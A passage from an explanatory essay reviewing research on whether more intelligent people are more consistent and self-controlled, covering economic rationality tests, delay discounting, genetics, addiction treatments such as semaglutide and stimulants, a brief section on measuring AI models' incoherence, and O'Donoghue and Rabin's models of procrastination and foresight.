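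Simple rules could explain this. Someone who always splits their money equally between two accounts can do so while remembering an eight-digit number. More intelligent people may be more likely to find a rule that avoids contradictions, or to apply one correctly.

### Do consistent people stay consistent elsewhere?

Researchers have often treated consistency as a trait, like height or intelligence. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested this by measuring the same people more than once and by reanalysing published data. They estimated reliability, meaning how well two measurements of a person agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect and below 0.5 is poor. In their experiment, 148 people repeatedly shared money with a friend, and the efficiency index had a reliability of 0.43 to 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed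 the choices. In Choi and colleagues' data, the reliability between the two halves of a participant's choices was 0.50.

Nitsch and colleagues think the main reason is that people's scores differ too little, since most are close to 1. This makes it hard to rank people, even if each score is fairly accurate.

Poor reliability also makes the link with intelligence look weaker than it is. The measured correlation between two traits is roughly

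measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If a measure of consistency has a reliability of 0.5 and an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation between them will be about 0.63 times the true one. A measured correlation of 0.2 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.32. The true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the measured one, but intelligence would still leave most of the differences in consistency between people unexplained.

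A bigger problem is that people who are consistent in experiments may not be consistent in daily life. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They tested 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases against GARP, and had each customer make 22 choices between accounts like those in the Dutch study. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were not significantly correlated.

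Unreliable measurement can't easily explain this. Supermarket scores from different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. But even if the supermarket score has a reliability of 0.15 and the experimental score 0.5, the two would have a correlation of about 0.27 if they measured the same trait. That would have been easy to detect in a sample of more than a thousand people.

Within experiments, consistency in one task carries over to others to some extent. In a second sample of 302 customers, people who made consistent choices about risk were also more consistent when they shared money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.41) and when they chose between ham and tomatoes (0.31). This may be partly because the tasks looked alike on the screen, so people could use the same rule for several of them. For example, people who kept picking options near the middle in the risk task were more than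 twice as likely as others to do the same when sharing money.

Chen and colleagues also gave the 1,055 shoppers seven questions from Raven's matrices. Each extra correct answer was associated with an experimental score only 0.3 points higher (standard error 0.2) and no difference in the supermarket score. But it was associated with a score 1.3 points higher on a measure that also penalises putting more points in the more expensive account, which is no more likely to pay out. More intelligent shoppers were therefore better at avoiding paying more for the same thing, but there was much less evidence that they ranked their options more coherently.

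Experience seemed to matter more for familiar choices in the shop than for abstract choices about points. People who visited the shop on ten more days a month scored about 2.4 points higher on consistency there. We can't tell whether practice made them more consistent or people with settled habits shop more often.

The supermarket results are also hard to interpret because people's tastes change. The customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, perhaps because vegetables are fresher in spring. If a shopper buys more vegetables each spring because she likes them better then, her purchases can violate GARP even if her preferences are coherent in every season and she endorses the change.

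### Does schooling make people more consistent?

Better-educated people may be more consistent because of what they learnt at school, or because consistent people stay in education longer. Two studies have tried to separate these explanations, with different results.

In "The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality" (2018), Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues studied a randomised programme in Malawi that gave secondary-school girls a year of financial support. The programme reduced absence and dropout and improved exam results. Four years later, the researchers gave the participants budget choices, and those who had received support chose more consistently. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for changes in cognitive and other skills, so a rise in measured intelligence doesn't seem to explain it.

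In "Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality" (2019), James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce studied a much older reform. In 1972, England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. About four decades later, the researchers gave 25 choices about risk to roughly 2,700 people born within three years of that date. The reform gave people more schooling, better qualifications and higher incomes, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of their decisions.

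The Malawian result is more convincing evidence about that programme because assignment was random. But money can change a family's life in other ways, so the benefit may not have come entirely from schooling. The English reform better isolates the effect of an extra year of school, though it mainly affected teenagers who wanted to leave, and any benefit could have faded by their late fifties. Schooling can probably make people more consistent in some circumstances, but the English result casts doubt on whether it always does. It also suggests that the gap in consistency between more and less educated Dutch people is partly due to who stays in school.

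### Variable but coherent preferences

Research on brain damage illustrates the difference between coherence and stability more clearly. The ventromedial frontal lobe, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps people judge how much they value things. In 2007, the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported that people with damage there were more likely than others to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 2011, Nathalie Camille and colleagues reported that such patients also violated GARP more often when choosing between bundles of snacks. Both results seemed to show that the damage makes preferences incoherent.

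But anyone whose choices vary will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. Suppose someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. Their usual choices fit the ranking A, B, C. If we ask about each pair once, and the choices vary independently, the chance of a cycle is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.17.

For someone who makes the same three choices 95%, 95% and 98% of the time, the chance is only about 2%. A researcher who sees only one set of answers from each person could easily conclude that the first has incoherent preferences and the second doesn't.

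Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable dealt with this problem by asking about the same pairs repeatedly. In "Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making" (2022), they compared people with this damage, people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and healthy people. The participants chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bar brands or gambles. People with ventromedial damage reversed their choices more often than the others. But once the researchers allowed for this variability, every one of them made choices compatible with transitive preferences, meaning preferences without cycles.

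This is good evidence that damage can make preferences much less stable without introducing a lasting contradiction. But the standard is fairly lenient. Someone who chose between every pair of options by tossing a coin would also meet it, because their choices wouldn't favour any cycle, yet few people would call that person's values coherent.

High intelligence doesn't protect people from the practical effects of such damage. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had lost much of this region in an operation to remove a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in an unwise business venture and struggled with ordinary decisions such as where to eat. Although a single case can't show how common this is, it shows that someone can keep the ability to reason about choices in the abstract and lose much of the ability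 to make them well.

### Are smarter agents less coherent?

In a 2023 blog post, "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment", the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, contrary to the usual view. He called an agent coherent if we can explain its behaviour well as the pursuit of a single, fixed set of goals, so his definition covers stability as well as coherence.

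Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea in a small survey about 60 entities, including AI models, animals, people and organisations. Some volunteers ranked the entities by intelligence and others by coherence, so that nobody's view of one trait could influence their ranking of the other. The entities that seemed smarter also tended to seem less coherent. But the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence, and he presented the survey as a pilot.

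These rankings may reflect how we judge behaviour more than the behaviour itself. A sea anemone does so few things that "eat and avoid being eaten" describes most of them. People have many more opportunities to act inconsistently, and we know far more about their failed diets, broken promises and changes of career. Even if the pattern is real, comparing anemones with humans doesn't show whether cleverer people are less coherent than other people. The experiments on people mostly provide weak evidence that they are more coherent.

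In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced people's impressions with a measurement. They gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from each other. They defined incoherence as

incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

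The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment, though in several cases larger and more capable models were more incoherent.

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that this measure of incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. The larger model has less error and its answers vary less, but its incoherence is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the small model. The critics also doubted that unreliable answers to test questions are much evidence of whether a system has coherent goals. Both objections seem right. The measure is useful for predicting whether an AI model will repeat the same mistake, but a model can do that without pursuing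 a goal.

The measure works even less well for a person's values, because it compares behaviour with a correct answer, and we have none for what someone should want. We could use the gambler's calm judgement on Monday that he shouldn't bet as the correct answer, and count each Friday bet as an error of 1. If he bets every Friday, all of his error is bias and his incoherence is 0. If he bets on one Friday in ten, his squared bias is 0.01 and his variance is 0.09, so his incoherence is 0.9. He would therefore score as far less coherent when he follows his own judgement nine times out of ten than when he never follows it.

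## Do more intelligent people resist impulses better, and does raising capability help?

A person can choose between accounts on a screen with perfect consistency and still place a bet they have sworn off. Resisting the bet means giving up something attractive now for something better later, and psychologists usually measure willingness to do that with questions about money. More intelligent people give more patient answers on average, but the difference is modest. Patience about money is also only weakly related to how well people can stop an action or how self-controlled they say they are.

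### Intelligence and patience

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies of the two traits. As Keidel and colleagues report, the average correlation was −0.23, so people with higher intelligence scores discounted delayed rewards less steeply. Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, which means that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in discounting. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance that someone of above-average intelligence is also more patient than average is

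1/2 + arcsin(0.23)/π = 0.57,

compared with 0.5 if the traits had nothing to do with each other. Imperfect measurement hides part of the link. If the reliability is 0.65 for the discounting questions and 0.8 for the intelligence tests, the true correlation is about −0.32, but even that would account for only 10% of the differences.

Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020), in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, question how far this average generalises. More than half of the 24 studies tested children. Of the three that didn't involve special groups, such as psychiatric patients or people with addictions, only one found a significant correlation. Yet in their own data from 1,206 healthy Americans aged 22 to 37, they found a similar correlation between general intelligence and patience, of 0.21 when the delayed reward was $200 and 0.25 when it was $40,000. Keidel and colleagues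 also cite later large studies with correlations between about 0.17 and 0.31. The link among ordinary adults seems small but real.

It is less clear why more intelligent people tend to be more patient. After Yeh and colleagues adjusted for income and education, only four of their 11 cognitive tests still predicted patience for both rewards. The best predictor, a vocabulary test, had correlations of just 0.18 and 0.19. This adjustment may go too far, because intelligence could make people more patient partly by keeping them in education. But the results do suggest that patience is more than a by-product of general intelligence.

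More intelligent people may choose to wait for larger rewards partly because they are better at working out the return. Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, note that turning down $20 now for $100 in five years earns simple interest of 80% a year, whereas turning down $90 for the same $100 earns about 2%. They gave 99 students credit for waiting only when the rate was at least 40%, and the more intelligent students scored higher. Someone who can work out the rate has a good reason to wait even if he is as keen to spend as anyone else, because he could borrow in the meantime and still come out ahead. This explanation doesn't extend to resisting a craving for a drink, which involves no similar calculation.

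The gambler could be very patient about money in general and still struggle to resist gambling on Friday nights, because even a patient person's preferences can reverse when a reward is close.

### What the genetic evidence adds

In the largest study of discounting so far, *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) analysed genetic data from 134,935 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe who had answered 27 questions about choosing between money now and money later. They calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise or lower another. Steeper discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with intelligence, −0.57 with educational attainment and only −0.16 with executive control. The correlation with intelligence is stronger than the −0.23 from ordinary testing,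 but all three genetic correlations reflect only common variants, which explained about 10% of the differences in discounting.

Steeper discounting also had genetic links with smoking, depression, obesity and dozens of other traits. Thorpe and colleagues then removed the genetic variation that discounting shares with intelligence, executive control and education, and 19 of 70 links with other traits remained. The correlation with taking up smoking fell from 0.32 to 0.12, and with tobacco use disorder from 0.38 to 0.13. The links with ADHD and opioid use disorder were no longer detectable, though removing the shared variation also made small links harder to detect.

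The genes that make people impatient overlap a lot, but not completely, with those that affect schooling and reasoning. Education mattered most in the subtraction. Thorpe and colleagues suggest this is partly because the study of education was the largest, and partly because getting through years of schooling takes patience. Their volunteers were older, richer and better educated than most Americans, and genetic correlations can't show which trait affects which.

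*Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* (Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in 4,972 American children of mainly European ancestry. Those with more of the genetic variants associated with steep discounting or low educational attainment were less patient at age 10 or 11. Variants associated with impulsive personality or weak inhibition made no detectable difference.

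Patience is not a reliable sign of healthy values. In *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011) found that, in studies of clinical patients, people with an addiction discounted more steeply than people without one by 0.61 standard deviations, which puts about 73% of patients above the average for people without an addiction. But people with anorexia or obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to discount less than others, and Thorpe and colleagues found genetic correlations with discounting of −0.19 for anorexia and −0.22 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone with anorexia may turn down food every day for a distant goal and, after recovering, think that the goal was never worth having. In *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026) also note that researchers have reported both too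 much and too little discounting across psychiatric diagnoses.

The correlations with anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder were among those that disappeared after the subtraction. This may mean that some variants that help people through school also make it easier to pursue a harmful goal to the end, although the correlations were small to begin with.

### What does self-control consist of?

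Psychologists measure self-control in at least two ways, and the results are only weakly correlated. In laboratory tests of executive control, a person has to stop a movement they have started or name the colour of a word while ignoring what it spells. In questionnaires, people rate how well statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation" describe them. In "A Meta-Analysis of the Convergent Validity of Self-Control Measures" (2011), Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between the tests and the questionnaires. The tests correlated with each other at only about 0.15. In 2018, Blair Saunders and colleagues found little or no relationship between the most popular questionnaire and two standard tests across five datasets covering 2,641 people.

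Patience about money is a poor match for both self-control questionnaires and inhibition tests. Keidel and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.15 between the questionnaires and discounting tasks, which measure this patience. The correlation rises to 0.21 when someone else fills in the questionnaire. They describe the evidence on inhibition tests as scant and inconsistent. In Yeh and colleagues' sample, neither conscientiousness nor a test of ignoring distracting arrows predicted patience. *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* studied 63 people and found that those who reported more symptoms of inattention and impulsiveness were no slower to stop an action, no worse at a memory test and no less patient.

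Brain imaging also gives little support to the idea that patient people are constantly overruling an urge. Many of them may just want the later reward more. If they were overruling an urge, patient choices should look different from impulsive ones in the brain, but Lakhani and colleagues combined 80 studies and didn't reliably find the expected difference. Activity in regions that represent value rose and fell with how much the person valued the reward, and regions involved in control were more active when the choice was difficult.

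Self-report questionnaires and reports from people who know the person are often better than the tests at predicting how someone's life goes, even though people can flatter themselves in self-reports. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed about 1,000 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. In "A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety" (2011), they reported that children whose parents, teachers and observers rated them as less self-controlled had more substance dependence, money problems and criminal convictions at 32. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for intelligence and social class, so intelligence and self-control seem to help in partly separate ways.

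Diary studies suggest that self-control questionnaires may be measuring how rarely people are tempted. In "Everyday Temptations" (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues gave 205 German adults a device that asked several times a day what they currently wanted, whether it conflicted with their goals and whether they were resisting it. People with high self-control scores reported fewer desires that conflicted with their goals, and they resisted less often. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) asked students about their temptations for a week and about their progress at the end of the semester. Students who had faced more temptations made less progress, while how hard they had tried to resist made no clear difference.

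These students may have been avoiding temptation, or they may have felt little of it in the first place. "A Stitch in Time" (Duckworth and colleagues, 2016) supports the first explanation to some extent. In this experiment, the researchers told one group of students to remove temptations before studying, for example by putting their phones out of sight, and told another to rely on willpower. The first group reported coming closer to their goals over the following week than the second.

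If this is what successful self-control looks like, intelligence could help in a way the laboratory tests don't measure. The gambler needs to notice that he nearly always bets in one pub and arrange to be elsewhere on Friday. That takes some memory and foresight, but not an unusual amount. He also needs to still want to stop on Thursday, when he makes his plans.

### Intelligence, education and addiction

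Studies that follow people from childhood have produced conflicting evidence on whether intelligence protects against addiction, as it should if it helps people resist their strongest impulses. In "IQ and Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality among Swedish Men and Women" (2015), Sjölund and colleagues found that Swedes with lower childhood intelligence scores were more likely to need hospital treatment or to die because of alcohol. Their social position as adults seemed to explain much of this difference. In Britain, David Batty and colleagues reported in 2008 that children with higher scores drank more at 30 and had more alcohol problems, especially if they were women. James White and Batty (2012) found that children with higher scores were also more likely to use some illegal drugs later in life.

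The Swedish study recorded hospital admissions and deaths, which are late outcomes that also depend on money, work and medical care, whereas the British studies asked people about their own habits. More intelligent people may be at least as willing as others to start using a drug, but better at keeping it from seriously harming them. That would fit the view that intelligence helps people manage an impulse without making them less likely to have it.

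Mendelian randomisation can help researchers test whether education itself protects people from addiction. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, and some variants are slightly more common in people who stay longer in education. If education is protective, people who inherit more of these variants should have fewer addictions. Addiction can't change which genes a person inherited, so researchers can rule out the explanation that it cut their schooling short.

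Daniel Rosoff and colleagues applied this method to data from about 780,000 people in "Educational Attainment Impacts Drinking Behaviors and Risk for Alcohol Dependence" (2019). They estimated that an extra 3.6 years of education halves the odds of alcohol dependence (95% confidence interval 18% to 68% reduction). But education didn't seem to change how much people drank in a week. Those with more of the variants drank on more days, and drank more wine, but they drank less on each occasion and binged less often. If the estimate is right, education moves people towards a pattern of drinking that causes them fewer problems.

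Eleanor Sanderson and colleagues asked whether education or intelligence explained a similar pattern in smoking. In "Mendelian Randomisation Analysis of the Effect of Educational Attainment and Cognitive Ability on Smoking Behaviour" (2019), they analysed the genetic variants for both together. They found that more education made people less likely to smoke, and that differences in general cognitive ability didn't explain this effect.

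The method assumes that the variants affect addiction only through education, which is doubtful because Thorpe and colleagues found that education and patience share a large part of their genetic basis. Someone who inherits variants linked to education may have inherited a more patient temperament, which would both keep them in school and make addiction less likely. Their parents also carry many of the same variants and may have given them a wealthier home. Education, or something closely tied to it, probably protects against addiction, but there is much less reason to think that reasoning ability itself does.

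### Training working memory

A better test would raise people's reasoning capacity and see whether their conduct changed. Researchers have mostly tried this with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. This is a plausible target because someone who easily loses track of a distant reward may settle for whatever is available now. In 2003, John Hinson and colleagues found that people seemed to place less value on delayed rewards while remembering a string of digits. Ana Franco-Watkins and colleagues then reanalysed the data and argued that the memory task had mainly made people's answers more random, which can look like impatience.

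Comparisons of working memory between people are no more encouraging. Keidel and colleagues report a study in which working memory did not help predict patience once intelligence was taken into account. In Yeh and colleagues' data, the small correlations between working memory and patience disappeared after adjustment for income and education.

In the first training trial, "Remember the Future" (2011), Warren Bickel and colleagues randomly assigned 27 people in treatment for stimulant addiction to memory exercises or to a version that supplied the answers. Only the people who did the real exercises discounted delayed rewards less steeply afterwards. The result was promising, but the trial was small, and that group's scores on other cognitive tests didn't improve.

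Later trials failed to repeat the result. In a trial of 56 methadone patients by Olga Rass and colleagues (2015), training improved some memory scores but not patience. Lotfi Khemiri and colleagues (2019) gave 50 people with alcohol use disorder several weeks of training or an easy version of it. The training improved verbal working memory but had no clear effect on how much people drank. Keidel and colleagues cite one more study in which training may have lowered discount rates, so the question isn't fully settled.

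One reason for these failures may be that the training doesn't increase general capability. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications in 2016 and found that people improved at the tasks they practised and at similar ones. They found no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group did some other activity. The trials therefore show that a few weeks of memory exercises don't help people resist impulses, but they don't test whether greater intelligence would.

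Keidel and colleagues describe a study by Trishala Parthasarathi and colleagues in which people with more vivid imaginations were less patient. Four weeks of practice in visualising things also made people discount delayed rewards slightly more than relaxation training did. These results are surprising because prompting people to picture particular future events tends to make them more patient. One suggested explanation is that a vivid imagination also makes the immediate reward more attractive. The study had only 38 participants, so the finding needs repeating.

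### Strengthening control with stimulants

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) are a more effective way to improve control in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who tend to be inattentive, restless or impulsive. These drugs raise dopamine and noradrenaline levels in the brain. In 2014, David Coghill and colleagues combined the results of trials in young people with ADHD and found that methylphenidate improved their ability to stop a response by about 0.4 standard deviations.

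Le Zhang and colleagues examined in the *BMJ* in 2025 whether treatment also changes how people behave outside the laboratory. They used Swedish records of 148,581 people diagnosed with ADHD between 2007 and 2020. They used a method called target trial emulation, in which researchers first plan an ideal randomised trial and then analyse records as closely to that plan as possible. They compared people who started medication within three months of diagnosis with those who didn't, and followed both groups for two years.

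| Outcome | First events per 1,000 person-years, medication | No medication | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance misuse | 58.7 | 69.1 | 15% lower |
| Transport accidents | 24.0 | 27.5 | 12% lower |
| Crime | 65.1 | 76.1 | 13% lower |
| Accidental injuries | 88.5 | 90.1 | 2% lower, not significant |

When the researchers counted repeated events as well as first ones, the rates of substance misuse and crime were both 25% lower in the medicated group. The medication may therefore help most when someone already has a pattern of acting against their own interests.

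Treatment was not randomly assigned, so those who started medication may have had more organised families or a stronger wish to change, and the researchers could adjust only for what the records contained. The result for accidental injuries is mildly reassuring, because a group that was simply more careful should have had clearly fewer of them. The drugs also may not work by strengthening self-control. Dopamine affects motivation too, so a student on medication may find homework less dull and need less self-control to do it.

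The same drugs have a different effect in healthy people. In "Not So Smart?" (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, the participants worked on puzzles that involved filling a knapsack with the most valuable combination of items without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer on each puzzle and tried more moves. But they chose their moves less well, were no more likely to find the best answer, and ended with slightly less valuable loads on average.

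People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Part of that may be chance, because anyone who does unusually well once will probably do less well next time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a drug that repairs a weakness will also improve normal ability. A knapsack puzzle doesn't test anyone's values, but the result gives some idea of how extra drive can go wrong. Modafinil might make the gambler study the form guide for longer without helping him resist the urge to bet.

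### Weakening the desire

The third approach is to reduce the desire itself rather than changing reasoning or control. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1 and makes people less hungry. Many people who took it to lose weight also lost interest in alcohol.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the drug in 48 people. For nine weeks, half received weekly injections of semaglutide and half received a placebo. Near the end of the trial, the researchers offered each person their favourite drink in the laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying the first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank considerably less, but only 25 people provided complete data for this comparison, partly because some chose not to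 drink at all.

People on the drug also reported less craving each week, had fewer drinks on the days they drank and cut down more on heavy drinking as the trial went on. But they drank on just as many days as the placebo group, and in the laboratory they didn't hold out for the money any longer than that group did. The drug seems to have made them want less alcohol once they had started drinking, rather than making them more patient or better at refusing the first drink.

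The researchers had excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or actively trying to drink less. So the drug changed people's behavior without their trying to change it, and some of them may have had no settled view that they should. A gambler in their position would bet smaller sums without reconsidering gambling.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger trial in people who did want help, reported in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. The 108 participants were Danish patients who also had obesity. The proportion of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with a placebo, according to HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). The difference of 14.7 points is four to five fewer heavy drinking days a month. Both groups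 also received cognitive behavioral therapy (NIH, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking*). The therapy could explain the large fall in the placebo group, but people also tend to seek treatment when their drinking is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway.

The benefit may not last or apply to everyone. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers collected no data on drinking after treatment stopped, and Psychiatric News' *GLP-1 drug significantly reduces problem drinking in individuals with AUD, obesity* says separate trials are still needed in people without obesity. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes an earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, which found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, though only 58 of the 127 patients finished. In an exploratory analysis, patients with obesity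 seemed to benefit, but the leanest patients may have drunk more.

A smaller trial in Colorado tested semaglutide tablets in 50 adults for eight weeks. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports fewer heavy drinking days among those who took the drug. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) covers what appears to be the same trial. It adds that the trial missed its main target, which concerned craving in the laboratory, and that participants didn't drink less often. These results make it less certain that semaglutide works by weakening the desire for alcohol. It could instead make people feel full or slightly sick after a few drinks. Many participants in these trials may also have worked out their treatment from side effects and weight loss, and people who know they are on the real drug may report drinking less.

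### Which approach changes conduct most?

Drugs have clearly done more than working-memory training. The evidence for a direct effect on a compulsive desire is strongest for semaglutide, because patients randomly assigned to take it drank heavily on noticeably fewer days. The evidence of causation is weaker for ADHD medication, but it has been linked to a wider range of benefits, including fewer road accidents and crimes. Working-memory training has done little beyond improving scores on memory tests.

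The sizes of these effects aren't comparable, however. The Swedish difference in substance misuse is about one fewer person with a first recorded event for every 96 people who take medication for a year. In the Danish trial, the average patient had several fewer heavy drinking days every month. The Danish effect looks much larger because those patients were already drinking heavily, so nearly all of them had room to improve, while most of the Swedes would have had no recorded substance misuse that year with or without medication.

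The comparison is also biased against reasoning, because semaglutide reduces appetite and methylphenidate improves inhibition, but memory training has never convincingly raised intelligence. The results of memory training therefore can't show whether greater reasoning capacity helps. Mendelian randomisation is more relevant because it concerns lifelong differences in education and ability. Its results suggest that something connected with education has a sizeable benefit, but they can't yet identify what it is.

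The patients also differed. People with ADHD have trouble with attention and control, and people with alcohol use disorder with a particular desire. Each drug was tried on the people most likely to benefit from it. Healthy people who took stimulants put in more effort but did no better. At most, these studies support the idea that it helps to treat whichever part of a person's decision-making has gone wrong, and in addiction that part doesn't usually seem to be reasoning.

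A fairer trial would randomly assign people with the same problem to a drug that reduces the desire, a drug that improves control, or several months of lessons in foreseeing and avoiding temptation, and record the same behaviour in each group for a year or more. It would also ask them beforehand, while they were calm and sober, how they wanted to behave. None of the trials here measured success against what participants had said they wanted. The Danish patients had asked for help with their drinking, so a fall in heavy drinking probably brought their conduct closer to their considered values, but for the American volunteers who weren't trying to cut down, the same change might only have improved their health.

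## Can foresight and skilled reasoning make matters worse?

Teaching people to foresee temptation might not help everyone. Someone who correctly predicts that they will give in later has less reason to hold out now, and someone who argues well can come up with better excuses. Economists have modeled the first problem precisely, but the evidence on the second is much less clear.

### One film and one chore

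O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), compare people who foresee their own lapses with people who don't. They use a simpler kind of discounting than Ainslie's hyperbola. A person gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by the same fraction, β, so the value of a plan today is

u₁ + β(u₂ + u₃ + … + u_T),

where *u* is how good each period will be. In their examples β is 1/2. A pleasure worth 10 today counts for 5 if it comes next week, and also for 5 if it comes next month.

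Suppose a woman has a free ticket for one film, which she can use on any of four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. If she weighted every week equally, she would wait for the last one.

Now suppose β is 1/2 and she is naive, meaning she expects to carry out whatever she plans today. In week 1, she compares 3 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and decides to wait. In week 2, she compares 5 with 6.5 and waits again. In week 3, the film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so she goes.

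A foresighted woman with the same preferences works backwards. She knows that in week 3 she would see the film worth 8. In week 2, that film would count for only 4 because it is a week away, so she would see the one worth 5 instead. In week 1, the film worth 5 counts for only 2.5, so she uses her ticket at once on the film worth 3. She sees the worst of the four films even though she predicted her own behaviour perfectly.

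O'Donoghue and Rabin then reverse the example. The woman must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and she will miss that week's film when she does. Her loss is therefore 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the week. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. The table shows what she compares each week, with later pleasures and losses halved.

| Week | Film, naive | Film, foresighted | Chore, naive | Chore, foresighted |
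|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 6.5: waits | 3 or 2.5: goes | 3 or 2.5: puts it off | 3 or 2.5: puts it off |
| 2 | 5 or 6.5: waits | 5 or 4: would go | 5 or 4: puts it off | 5 or 6.5: does it |
| 3 | 8 or 6.5: goes | 8 or 6.5: would go | 8 or 6.5: puts it off | 8 or 6.5: would put it off |
| 4 | 13: would go | 13: would go | 13: has to do it | 13: would have to do it |

The naive woman always thinks she will write the report next Saturday, and so she misses the best film. The foresighted woman knows that if she reaches week 3 without writing it, she will put it off until week 4. In week 2 she therefore chooses between a cost of 5 now and a cost of 13 later, which she discounts to 6.5, and she writes the report then. Because she knows this in week 1, she can safely take that week off.

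In this model, a foresighted person never acts later than a naive one with the same β, because she expects less from waiting. That helps if she tends to delay, but usually hurts if she tends to take rewards too soon.

The harm can be large even if her bias is small. Suppose that β is 0.9 and a prize is worth 1 in week 1 and grows by 10% a week, reaching 9.85 in week 25. If the foresighted person expects to take the prize next week, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 to her, so she takes the 1 immediately. The naive person holds out until week 24 and gets 8.95. People in experimental games rarely reason backwards over so many steps, so I would not expect many real people to give in at the very start for this reason. But a gambler who is sure that he will bet at some point this month may well see no point in holding off tonight.

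Foresight can also make people too strict. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper and can do it on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. When all costs and benefits are given full weight, doing it on those days is worth 9, 10 and 5 respectively. Saturday is best, but a foresighted person knows that on Saturday she would put the work off until Sunday, so she does it on Friday.

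Foresight may still save a person from a later temptation that is very attractive and even more harmful than the earlier ones. A gambler who knows he could not resist a casino trip on Saturday might be better off spending his gambling money on lottery tickets on Thursday.

The foresighted filmgoer's real problem is that she cannot make her later selves wait. In week 1, a guaranteed seat at the last film counts for 6.5 and tonight's film counts for 3, so she would give her ticket to a friend who promised to keep it until week 4. The naive woman would see no need for this, because she already expects to wait. If both have such a friend, the foresighted woman sees the film worth 13, while the naive one still sees the film worth 8.

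### Do people bind themselves?

An arrangement like this is a commitment device, which removes or penalises a later choice. In "Tying Odysseus to the Mast" (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of them opened one. In "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is" (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass a test than those who didn't, and the difference remained after a year.

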